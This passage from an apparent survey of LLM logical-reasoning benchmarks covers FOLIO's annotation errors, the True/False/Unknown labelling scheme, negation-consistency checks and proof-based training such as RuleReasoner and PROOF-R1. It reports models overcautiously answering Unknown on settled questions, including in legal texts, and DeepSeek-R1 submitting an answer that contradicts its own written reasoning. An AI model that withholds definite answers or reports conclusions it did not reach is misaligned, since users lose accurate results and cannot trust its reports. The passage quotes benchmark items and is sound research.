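The Lean scores count only answers that compiled, which were 98% of GPT-5's answers and 95% of DeepSeek-R1's. GPT-5 got about 29 answers wrong in an average run, and in about 22 of these it was overcautious, answering Unknown when the correct label was True or False.

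A checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the English. In one problem about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 wrote a formula for a design that Max adores. It had concluded in its written reasoning that the answer was Unknown, but it submitted True, and the dataset's label was False.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models come close to full marks on a related test. *QMFOL* (2026) uses 2,880 generated first-order logic problems with the same three labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% at a high reasoning setting but 60.3% with reasoning switched off. These scores cannot be added to the table because the problems are different from FOLIO's, but they make it less likely that three-way deduction itself keeps strong models below 90% on FOLIO. The dataset itself may account for part of the remaining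 gap.

### Errors in the formulas

FOLIO can contain wrong labels and wrong formulas. A wrong label affects every model's score on the True, False or Unknown question. A wrong formula does not directly affect a model that reads only the English, but it misleads anyone who uses the formulas as a reference for translation, and it makes the check on the labels less reliable.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, inspected FOLIO's whole validation set by hand and found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of its instances. (MALLS is a separate set of sentences and formulas written by GPT-4.) The 275 instances are 73 whole stories and 202 single conclusions. A story averages about six sentences and counts as incorrect if the formula for any of them is wrong, so 42.5% is not the share of FOLIO's questions with wrong answers.

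Of the 117 incorrect instances, 29 had syntax errors, such as unmatched parentheses, and 88 had formulas that parsed but had the wrong meaning. The 275 instances contain about 640 sentences. If each incorrect instance had only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong. The share is higher if some stories have more than one wrong sentence.

A story about Bonnie, a member of a school club, contains several. One premise states that young children and teenagers in the club are students at the school if they wish to further their academic careers and educational opportunities. With the names shortened, the original formula was

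∀x (Club(x) ∧ (Child(x) ⊕ Teen(x)) ∧ Wish(x, career)) → Studen(x) ∧ Attend(x),

and it should be

∀x (Club(x) ∧ (Child(x) ∨ Teen(x)) ∧ Wish(x, career) ∧ Wish(x, education) → Student(x) ∧ Attend(x)).

The original omits educational opportunities and uses ⊕ ("one or the other but not both") where the English needs an ordinary "or". Its most serious fault is a parenthesis that closes before the arrow, which ends the scope of "for all x" too early, so the x on the right no longer refers to the people on the left. The misspelling "Studen" does not affect the logic, because the story repeats it throughout. But elsewhere a formula has "bonne" for Bonnie, which a prover treats as a different person. Another formula has inactive members chaperoning "highSchoolDances", while the rule about chaperones uses "highSchoolDance", so a prover cannot connect the two.

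The conclusion that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows is correctly labeled Unknown. But its original formula used a predicate that appears in none of the premises, so a prover couldn't have proved or disproved it even if the English premises had settled it. A mismatch like this between formulas usually produces Unknown, so any check that only compares labels catches the error when the label is True or False but misses it when the label is Unknown.

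Other problems are in the English, where Brunello and colleagues marked 49 instances as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. In one pattern they describe, a list of types leaves open whether the types can overlap, as in the turkey premise. Another pattern is "either … or", which FOLIO's writers had agreed to use only for exclusive choices. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, found that FOLIO's formulas did not treat it consistently. The formula for "A man is either kind or evil" excluded being both, while the one for an animal that is either a rabbit or a squirrel did not.

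### Errors in the labels

Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels and give the rate as 8.4%, which fits the 202 conclusions, the only instances with labels. The 17 corrections would be 6.2% of all 275 instances.

Three other audits of the validation set used different tests, and their counts differ accordingly:

| Audit | Problems with formulas | Problems with labels or premises |
|---|---|---|
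| Olausson and colleagues, 2023 | 4 with unbalanced parentheses, 10 with the wrong number of formulas | 8 labels that disagree with the formulas |
| Ni and colleagues, March 2026 | 10 repaired automatically, 39 left for manual review | about 3 possible label errors |
| Kim and colleagues, April 2026 | not counted | 7 with contradictory premises, 1 wrong label |
| Brunello and colleagues, June 2026 | 117 of 275 instances | 17 of 202 labels |

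Olausson and colleagues ran FOLIO's formulas through the theorem prover Prover9 and checked each disagreement with the labels by hand. They removed all 22 faulty items from a set of 204, which left 182. A disagreement can come from a wrong label or a wrong formula, so the eight they found may include correct labels with wrong formulas.

Ni and colleagues used another prover, Vampire. They first tested whether a story's premises were consistent, then whether the conclusion or its negation followed. The formulas gave the expected label for 154 of the 203 validation items. For the rest, one language model diagnosed translation errors and another corrected them, until the prover returned the expected label or the attempts ran out. This repaired only 10 items. A larger share of the training set was unresolved, 304 of 1,001 items. The method is also biased toward the existing labels, because a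 repair counts as successful whenever it reproduces the label, even if the label is wrong and the formulas were changed to fit it.

Kim and colleagues found their eight faulty problems by asking models to prove each conclusion True and, separately, to prove it False. If a story is consistent and the formulas translate it faithfully, at most one of these proofs can succeed. When both succeeded, sometimes the translation was wrong, and sometimes the story's premises contradicted each other, so that no label was right.

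Automatic methods have trouble telling bad labels from bad translations. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate problems labelled True or False in FOLIO's training set into formulas for the prover Vampire. Even after retries, Vampire's answer matched the dataset's label for only 71% of the problems whose formulas ran, compared with 99% for ProofWriter. Because a mismatch can come from the label or the translation, a human audit such as Brunello's is better evidence about the labels. Its two reviewers initially disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether the original formula was correct, so its totals are not exact either.

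### Which accuracy rose after correction

Brunello and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points after their corrections. The task was translation, not answering True, False or Unknown. A model received a sentence and a list of predicates with their meanings, and had to write a formula logically equivalent to the reference:

| Model | Original references (%) | Corrected references (%) |
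|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

Some of the increase may come from easier input, since the corrections also changed the list of predicates given to the model. Even so, the original references made the three models look almost equal, with Gemma leading GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points before correction and 12.7 after. Errors in a reference penalise a model most when it gets the sentence right, so they shrink the gaps between the best models.

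FOLIO's original translation score avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reference formulas. The inference engine derives a label from the model's own formulas, and the score is the percentage of labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 51.7% when given no examples. But Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, object that a story with one mistranslated sentence gets the same score as a story with every sentence mistranslated.

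The errors also make small score differences on the main task less meaningful. If the 17 corrected labels are right, a perfect reasoner would score about 92% against the original labels, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong ones. Chance adds a standard error of about 2.4 points for a model that scores 86% on 203 questions. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-5 is about three questions, which is no evidence that it reasons better. Olausson and colleagues tested a similar gap on 182 questions, where GPT-4 scored 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 72.5% with a prover. The difference of five answers was not significant (p = 0.58).

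Gemini 2.5 Flash's two scores, by contrast, differ by 26 questions on the same items with the same labels. Most of that difference comes from False conclusions, where the solver raised accuracy from 44% to 77%. Comparing two models a few points apart requires at least the same corrected items for both and a statistical test based on which questions each model got right. Published FOLIO scores often don't use the same corrected items, since some studies drop faulty items, some repair them and some keep them all.

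### P-FOLIO's written proofs

FOLIO came with labels and formulas but no proofs, so a model could reach the right label by bad reasoning without anyone noticing. In *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) added a human-written proof for each of the 1,430 conclusions. At each step, the annotator chose one or two premises or earlier results, wrote what follows in English and named the inference rule. The protocol didn't allow proof by contradiction or by cases. Short proofs took five minutes on average and proofs of six or more steps took about an hour.

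One proof is about the LaLaurie House, which is a creepy haunted house or a terrifying building on Halloween. All terrifying buildings on Halloween are creepy haunted houses, so the LaLaurie House is one in either case. All creepy haunted houses are mansions, no mansions are in urban areas, and all skyscrapers are in urban areas, so the house is a mansion and not a skyscraper. The conclusion to judge is that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, it is not a mansion. The condition holds because the house is exactly one of the two, a creepy haunted house, but it is also a mansion, so the conclusion is False.

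The annotator's proof of this argument is numbered up to step 14, but a more direct proof needs about half as many steps. FOLIO's proofs have 0 to 20 steps, and 26% have more than five, but these counts are for the proof one person wrote, which is not necessarily the shortest. A model may also find a valid proof that is completely different from the annotator's.

GPT-4 still did worse on questions that needed longer proofs. It answered most questions correctly when the human proof had one to five steps, about half when it had six to ten, and none when it had 16 or more. Yu and colleagues also read the model's proofs and found faulty reasoning in 10.7% of those that reached the right label. Accuracy was therefore 65.2% on labels alone, but 58.2% when the proof also had to be correct.

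The proofs also improve models' accuracy when used as examples or training data. Putting 60 worked proofs in GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 80.6%. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on FOLIO's labels alone brought its accuracy to 70.2%, and adding the proofs raised that to 76.3%. The tuned model also did better on datasets it hadn't trained on, including ProofWriter's electricity problems, where it scored 60.8% after training without proofs and 66.7% with them. On the two other outside datasets, most of the improvement came from training without proofs, which raised accuracy by 13 points on each. Adding the proofs raised it by another 4.5 and 2.8 points.

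## What True, False and Unknown answers measure

A yes/no test of reasoning asks whether a statement follows from the theory. A three-way test also asks whether its negation follows. Suppose the theory about Charlie, Erin and Dave includes the extra rule "White people are not quiet". Neither "Dave is quiet" nor "Erin is quiet" follows, so the yes/no answer is No for both. But Dave is white and therefore cannot be quiet, while Erin might be. The three labels keep these cases apart, because each one combines the answers to two yes/no questions:

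| Does the statement follow? | Does its negation follow? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | Charlie is quiet |
| No | Yes | False | Dave is quiet |
| No | No | Unknown | Erin is quiet |

A consistent theory never gives two Yes answers.

A model that treats every statement it can't prove as false can still get full marks on the yes/no version, but it gets every Unknown wrong on the three-way version. A model can also lose marks on the three-way version by relying on what it knows about the world, because even a well-known fact is Unknown if the text neither states nor implies it.

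The best recent models can distinguish "disproved" from "not proved" when the prompt explains the convention. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave six models sets of rules along with one of four ways to read "not". One of these readings has a third value, "undefined", for statements caught in a loop, such as "Erin is kind" after the rule "Big people are kind" was added to the theory. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. The older o4-mini scored 81% on the reading with "undefined", because it identified such loops but then answered false. This is again the mistake of treating an unsettled statement as refuted, although "undefined" is not the same as an open-world Unknown. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading.

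### Why Unknown is the costly label

A reasoner can answer True as soon as it finds a proof of the statement, or False as soon as it finds a proof of its negation. Unknown means that neither proof exists, which no single chain of steps can show. In ProofWriter, forward chaining has to derive everything it can from the facts and rules before a reasoner can conclude that neither the statement nor its negation follows.

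Another way to show that a statement is Unknown is to describe two situations that fit the theory, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. For example, Erin could be kind and young but neither big nor quiet, or she could be young, big and quiet but not kind. Both situations satisfy every rule, so neither "Erin is quiet" nor its negation follows from the theory. Finding such a pair can be hard, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of first-order premises, whether a given statement can be proved from them.

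A language model can stop this work early and answer Unknown, and it gets full credit if the correct label is Unknown.

### The negation check

An easy way to catch some of these errors is to also ask the model about the statement's negation. If it answers True to one, it should answer False to the other, and if it answers Unknown to one, it should answer Unknown to both. This check doesn't require knowing the correct label.

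Here are made-up answers from a model to six questions about the theory above, and to the same questions with "not" added:

| Statement | Correct label | Answer | Answer for the negation | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True | False | Yes |
| Charlie is kind | True | True | Unknown | No |
| Dave is quiet | False | False | False | No |
| Erin is quiet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
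| Erin is kind | Unknown | Unknown | True | No |
| Dave is kind | Unknown | False | True | Yes |

An ordinary test includes only the statements in the first column, where the model gets five out of six right, or 83%. It gets only two of the six negated questions right, so its accuracy on all twelve is 58%. The model fails the check on three pairs, and at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. "Dave is kind" passes the check even though both answers are wrong, because the model consistently treated a missing proof as a disproof.

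Real models have similar trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) paired ordinary questions with versions containing "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases and otherwise repeated their original answer. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded logic problems and found that GPT-5.4 stayed consistent on all the multi-hop problems but on only half of the problems with nested negation.

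Answering Unknown every time is the easiest way to pass the check. It would also score about 33% on FOLIO, based on 1,204 of its conclusions, for which *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) counts 460 True, 351 False and 393 Unknown labels.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a small model that comes close to doing this. For each of 204 FOLIO items, they asked whether the statement H follows and whether its negation ¬H follows. They then measured p, the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no", and computed two numbers:

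commitment: c = p(H) + p(¬H)

violation: v = max(0, c − 1)

Consistent premises cannot support both H and ¬H, so the two probabilities count as a contradiction if they sum to more than 1. But any sum of 1 or less gives a violation of zero, even if the model answers "no" to every question. The researchers counted an answer as True or False only if one probability was at least 0.6 and at least 0.1 above the other. They counted all other answers as Unknown.

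| Model | Answered True or False (%) | Accuracy on those answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.7 | 56.5 | 44.1 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 0.025 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79.4 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 0.698 |

Qwen2.5-3B looks the most consistent, but it answered True or False on only 15 of the 204 items. About 66 of its 78 correct answers were Unknown. TinyLlama contradicted itself to some degree on every item, yet its overall accuracy was only four points lower. These models are far weaker than current ones. However, any model can lower its violation score by abstaining, so the check is informative only alongside the share of questions it answers True or False.

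### When the model is unsure

Huang and colleagues, whose formal definitions of the three labels appeared earlier, distinguish two kinds of Unknown. An Unknown is genuine if the premises settle neither side. It is "epistemic" if the premises do settle the matter but the model answers Unknown because it is uncertain or has missed the proof. Their method uses the negation check to find and correct the epistemic ones, without any training or a logic solver:

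1. Ask the model to label H and, separately, ¬H. Accept the answer if the two labels mirror each other and are not both Unknown.
2. Ask again about each side that came back Unknown. To stay with Unknown, the model should name the missing premise.
3. If only one side now has a definite label, use it to work out the other.
4. If both sides are still Unknown, ask two yes/no questions, whether H follows and whether ¬H follows. One Yes and one No settle the label, and any other combination leaves it Unknown.
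5. If both sides have definite labels that clash, ask the model to choose between the two consistent options.

A clear True or False takes two calls to the model, while an Unknown that survives every step takes six. The method used all six on 54% of the items with GPT-5.2 and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the results on FOLIO's 204 validation items, in per cent except for the last column:

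| Model | Accuracy | True or False items answered Unknown | Unknown items answered Unknown | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one call | 63.7 | 41.5 | 88.4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, full method | 68.1 | 36.3 | 88.4 | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 42.2 | 72.6 | 81.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method | 49.0 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 4.91 |

One of the corrected items concerns the Picuris Mountains, which really are in New Mexico. FOLIO labels the statement "The Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico" False, but GPT-5.2 answered True when asked once. In the full method, GPT-5.2 answered Unknown for the statement and True for its negation, so the method returned False.

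GPT-5.2 gained 4.4 points without losing any accuracy on genuine Unknowns. Claude gained more, but it labelled 21 genuine Unknowns True or False, up from 13. Both models read formulas instead of English and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which helps explain their low scores.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the negation check, because Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a majority vote over the same number of calls. An earlier version with three calls and no yes/no questions did no better than a single call on 500 training items, which suggests that extra calls alone are not enough. But better instructions can also produce gains of this size. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, raised GPT-4.1-mini's FOLIO accuracy from 75.1% to 81.3% by warning it in the prompt about its most common types of error.

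Written reasoning makes a much larger difference. *QMFOL* has 960 problems for each label, so it shows which labels models confuse. These are error rates in per cent:

| Model | True items answered Unknown | False items answered Unknown | Unknown items answered True or False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.6 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
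| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 22.7 | 87.7 | 8.0 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got 92% of the Unknown items right, but it answered Unknown so often that more than half of its Unknown answers were wrong. The 92% is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises undecided questions. With high reasoning, it made about 75 errors in 2,880 problems, and in about 55 of them it answered Unknown when the correct answer was False.

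For example, one False item had the conclusion that some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. The premises imply that no animal with webbed feet and no stripes builds nests, so the conclusion is false. GPT-5.4 found that the premises don't prove that such an animal exists, but it missed the proof that none does, and answered Unknown. *QMFOL* attributes errors like this partly to models' tendency to reason forward from the premises, which can reach a true conclusion directly but may never derive the negation of a false one.

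Models are also too cautious with less artificial texts. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models asked to verify that one court decision had overruled another often answered Unknown even when the text clearly stated that it had.

### Remembered facts and supplied text

Models can also make the opposite mistake and use outside knowledge to answer True or False when the premises leave the question open. In one *QMFOL* problem, a premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises don't define Mersenne numbers, so the label is Unknown. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered True, using the outside fact that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd. With reasoning on, it scored 77.9% on mathematical topics but 96.7% on university life, although the logical structures were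 identical. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about the same on every topic.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of remembered facts more directly, using open questions instead of the three labels. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing its names, dates and numbers. They kept dates in order and made sure totals still added up, so each question required the same reasoning. A model that works only from the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious texts.

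All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that needed reasoning other than arithmetic or dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% overall, so it made 78% more errors.

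One possible explanation is that models skip the reasoning and recall the real answer. If so, their wrong answers about a fictitious text should often match the correct answer for the original article. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers did, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main source of these errors, but they could not identify what is. Their count covers only failures on fictitious texts, so recall may still help models answer questions about real texts.

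Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-changed text contains false claims about people and places from the model's training data, which may cause more errors than a text about people who weren't in that data.

Some questions asked for information that the text didn't contain, so the correct response was to decline to answer. These questions are the closest equivalent to an Unknown item. On the reasoning questions among them, the change in score from real to fictitious texts ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 4.2.

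### Right answers from faulty steps

A correct True or False can also rest on bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues examined 10,830 chains of reasoning, which ten models had written for 1,083 problems. The problems came from ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA-OOD, a generated dataset about made-up categories such as "gorpus". GPT-4o translated each step into a formula, as it had done with the problems themselves, and Vampire tested whether it followed from the premises. Vampire then tested whether the correct steps were enough to prove the answer. This divides the right answers into four classes:

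| | Correct steps prove the answer | Correct steps do not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong steps | T1: a sound proof | T3: true statements, but no proof |
| Some wrong steps | T2: a proof with an unnecessary error | T4: errors and no proof |

In a T2 example, the question was whether the dog needs the bear. GPT-4o's proof correctly included the fact that the tiger eats the dog and the rule that if someone eats the dog then the dog needs the bear. It also included the claim that the dog eats the dog, which the premises don't support, but the proof works without that step. In a T3 example, GPT-3.5 was given the statement "Fiona is not big" to judge but proved that Anne is big, so its answer was right only by coincidence.

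Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how well they reasoned. On ProntoQA-OOD, DeepSeek-R1 gave a sound proof more than 96% of the time, while general models such as Llama-3.1-8B often reached the right answer without a valid proof. All the conclusions Zheng and colleagues used from this dataset are True, so a model that always agreed would have had perfect accuracy. ProofWriter was harder, and even reasoning models sometimes reached the right label there without a valid proof. Some models also tended to answer False when unsure, an answer that is sometimes right by luck.

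The results for FOLIO are less reliable, because the translation problems described earlier left about 32% of its cases unanalysed. Translation errors can also make the audit count correct steps as errors. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, but GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't support.

Zheng and colleagues left out problems labeled Unknown. Auditing those would require a different method, because a correct answer of Unknown has no proof to check. A model may write only valid steps and still miss the one that would prove the statement true or false.

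## RuleReasoner, PROOF-R1 and other ways of tuning a model to use rules in its prompt

A model trained only on the labels True, False and Unknown can learn to give right answers with faulty steps. Researchers have therefore tried other training signals: written proofs to imitate, rewards for reasoning to the right final answer, rewards for individual steps that a program has verified, and formulas that a logic solver can run. All these methods keep the facts and rules in the prompt during both training and use. The changes to the weights are meant to teach the model how to draw inferences from rules, not the rules themselves.

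High scores on problems like the training problems are weak evidence that a model can use rules in its prompt, since BERT reached such scores on SimpleLogic by relying on statistical features. Good results on new kinds of rules, longer proofs and other datasets are stronger evidence.

### Worked proofs in English and in symbols

In supervised fine-tuning on proofs, a model learns to reproduce a reference solution to each problem. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked whether those solutions should be written in English or in logical symbols. They tuned two models on 9,500 problems from FLD and 3,200 from ProntoQA, which are both generated datasets. FLD belongs to the same family as FLD×2, a 2024 corpus designed to cover logical rules broadly and systematically.

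They wrote the solutions in four styles. The English style would have "Charlie is blue, and blue people are kind, so Charlie is kind." The structured symbolic style first defines predicates such as Blue(x), then translates every sentence, then derives conclusions in symbols. A filtered version keeps only the facts the proof needs, and a direct version skips the definitions. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B in per cent:

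| Training solutions | FLD | ProntoQA | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| English | 67.5 | 99.6 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Symbolic, structured | 63.2 | 99.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Symbolic, filtered | 66.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Symbolic, direct | 52.8 | 98.8 | 53.9 | 48.3 |

The last two datasets were not in the training data. Training on English proofs raised accuracy on Multi-LogiEval by 31 points, although worked examples in the untuned model's prompt raised it by 19. On FOLIO, the training added 2.4 points, or about five of the 203 questions. Zhou and colleagues cite both datasets as evidence of strong generalisation, but the FOLIO result hardly supports that.

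The gains carried over better to longer proofs. After training on three-step ProntoQA problems, accuracy reached 99.6% on five-step ones. On FLD, the training proofs had up to 15 steps. Accuracy on problems with 16 to 19 steps was about 10% lower than on those with 12 to 15, which left the tuned models roughly level with GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each written step was valid. Before tuning, with worked examples in the prompt, only 4.5% of Llama's solutions had no invalid steps. Tuning on English proofs raised this to 40.9%, and tuning on structured symbolic proofs raised it to 35.0%. But with English proofs, the share of solutions in which every step served a later one fell from 17.4% to 8.5%, so the model had learned to write valid steps but not to tell which ones it needed. With structured symbolic proofs, 24.7% of solutions kept every step to a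 single inference, compared with 13.0% for English proofs. GPT-4.1-mini was right on more than 98% of 200 hand-checked steps, but one misjudged step is enough to fail a long solution, so the true shares may be higher.

### RuleReasoner's reward for the right answer

Supervised tuning needs someone, or some other model, to write the solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. Liu, Li and Zheng (2026), in *RuleReasoner*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights this way on eight reasoning datasets, including ProofWriter and FOLIO. For each question, the model writes 64 responses with reasoning. A response earns +1 if its final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise, whatever its steps look like. The training then compares each response i with the rest of its group:

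Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with positive A more probable and those with negative A less probable. If 16 of the 64 responses are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each right response gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 64 are right or all 64 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

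Questions the model has already mastered therefore waste computation. RuleReasoner's main addition is to draw more questions from the datasets on which the model is doing badly. After each training step, it updates a running average r̃ of the rewards for each dataset, then gives the dataset the sampling weight

w = exp((1 − r̃)/τ) + ε,

and divides by the sum of all the weights. With the values used for the larger model, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a dataset with an average reward of 0.4 supplies about 2.6 times as many questions as one with an average of 0.9. The ε term keeps some questions coming from every dataset. Liu and colleagues also shuffle the order of the rules in each prompt, so that the model can't rely on their position.

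They tested the 8-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks that were not in the training mix: ProverQA, a set of first-order logic problems written with the help of a theorem prover, and parts of two general reasoning collections, BigBench Hard and BigBench Extra Hard. The table compares its average accuracy, in per cent, with that of the same base model trained in two other ways. GRPO is the standard form of the reinforcement learning algorithm, without the changing weights.

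| Training | Eight training datasets | Three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 81.9 | 66.6 |
| GRPO | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| RuleReasoner | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Supervised tuning beat GRPO on the familiar datasets but scored nine points lower on the new ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning doesn't generalise well to unseen rules. However, the supervised score on the familiar datasets seems to come from models tuned on one dataset each, and the score on the new ones from a model tuned on all eight. Most of RuleReasoner's advantage on the unseen benchmarks comes from reinforcement learning in general, and its dataset weighting adds about six points.

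How much the training improved on the base model is less clear. The paper gives the base model's average on the unseen benchmarks as 34.2% in one table and 14.2% in another. In the second table, it scores 13.4% on ProverQA, far below guessing. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer, so learning to give one would look like a gain in reasoning. An experiment with other training data supports this. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics alone raised the ProverQA score to 38.8%, while the same algorithm on the eight rule datasets raised it to 73.6%. The 35-point difference is a better estimate of what practice with rules contributed than the full gain over the base model.

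RuleReasoner scored 76.6% on ProverQA, 68.9% on BigBench Extra Hard and 99.6% on BigBench Hard, though Liu and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen some of the BigBench Hard questions in pretraining. Averaged over the three benchmarks, accuracy was 86.7% on the easiest questions and 63.0% on the hardest.

RuleReasoner was trained partly on ProofWriter and FOLIO, so its scores on them, 97.0% and 84.7%, don't measure transfer to new datasets. The FOLIO score is also hard to interpret because the paper lists 1,208 training and 242 test questions, which doesn't match FOLIO's own split. Some test stories may therefore also have appeared in training with different conclusions. The comparisons with larger models are doubtful too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.0% on ProofWriter, worse than guessing. If the 2,048-token output limit also applied to it, its long reasoning may have been cut off before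 it reached an answer.

### PROOF-R1's reward for verified steps

RuleReasoner gives full reward to a correct answer even if the model guessed it. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, introduced PROOF-R1, which also scores each step of the proof. The model must write its proof as a list in which every entry gives a conclusion, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, and the inference rule it uses. An inference rule is a general pattern of valid argument, such as "from *if A then B* and *not B*, conclude *not A*", and it holds in every theory, unlike a rule such as "Kind people are young".

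In one ProverQA problem, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, and he doesn't have raw talent. If he is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. He achieves success. So he is dedicated and doesn't stay humble. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B concluded from the first two premises that he is not dedicated, then answered that he stays humble.

In PROOF-R1, a checking program catches the mistake by testing whether the formulas that each step cites entail its conclusion, with the same kind of solver test that *TANSAR* uses for FOLIO. "Jayceon is not dedicated" fails the test, and any later step that cites it fails as well. Each step receives one of four rewards:

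- 0 if the program can't read it
- 0.1 if it is readable but its conclusion doesn't follow
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows, but the named inference rule doesn't fit or the step only repeats something
- 1 if it passes every check

The training compares this reward with the recent average for steps that use the same inference rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. A second reward, for a correct final answer, goes only to the steps that the answer depends on, which the program finds by tracing the citations backwards. Withholding this reward from valid but unnecessary steps is meant to discourage the kind of padding that Llama produced after training on English proofs.

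Zhang and colleagues trained on ProverQA and tested on other datasets without further training. These are the results in per cent:

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | After supervised tuning | After PROOF-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProofWriter | 48.7 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FOLIO | 49.7 | 58.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProofWriter | 80.9 | 82.2 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | FOLIO | 88.9 | 85.6 | 90.8 |

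Both models improved a lot on ProofWriter. The FOLIO test had only 51 problems with three responses each, and the stronger model got three more of the 153 responses right. Its proofs improved far more than its answers. The share of steps whose conclusions followed logically rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, and the share that also fitted the inference rule they named rose from 38.9% to 59.7%.

FOLIO proofs also use inference rules that ProverQA's proofs don't. Zhang and colleagues identified seven such families, all about "for all" and "there exists". One of them chains general statements, so that "blue people are kind" and "kind people are young" give "blue people are young" without mentioning anyone in particular. They sorted Qwen3-8B's FOLIO steps by whether the named rule belonged to a family seen in training. The figures are shares of steps, in per cent:

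| Training | Rule family | Conclusion follows | Step also fits the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seen | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| None | Unseen | 63.2 | 34.9 |
| Supervised | Seen | 62.0 | 39.8 |
| Supervised | Unseen | 67.5 | 45.7 |
| PROOF-R1 | Seen | 81.6 | 58.9 |
| PROOF-R1 | Unseen | 86.2 | 63.1 |

PROOF-R1 improved the unseen families at least as much as the seen ones, which suggests that the training did more than drill eight patterns of argument. But "unseen" only means absent from the ProverQA training. The FOLIO prompt names and defines all seven families, and the model had probably met such patterns in pretraining. The prompt also gives every premise as a formula beside the English, so the model doesn't have to translate. And each model chose when to use which inference rule, so the rows compare different steps.

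The step checks appear sound, since three other logic tools gave exactly the same rates as the original solver on 6,129 ProverQA responses. The checks can't help with Unknown answers, because Zhang and colleagues define the task as choosing an answer that the premises entail and proving it, and an Unknown answer has no such proof.

### Letting a solver apply the rules

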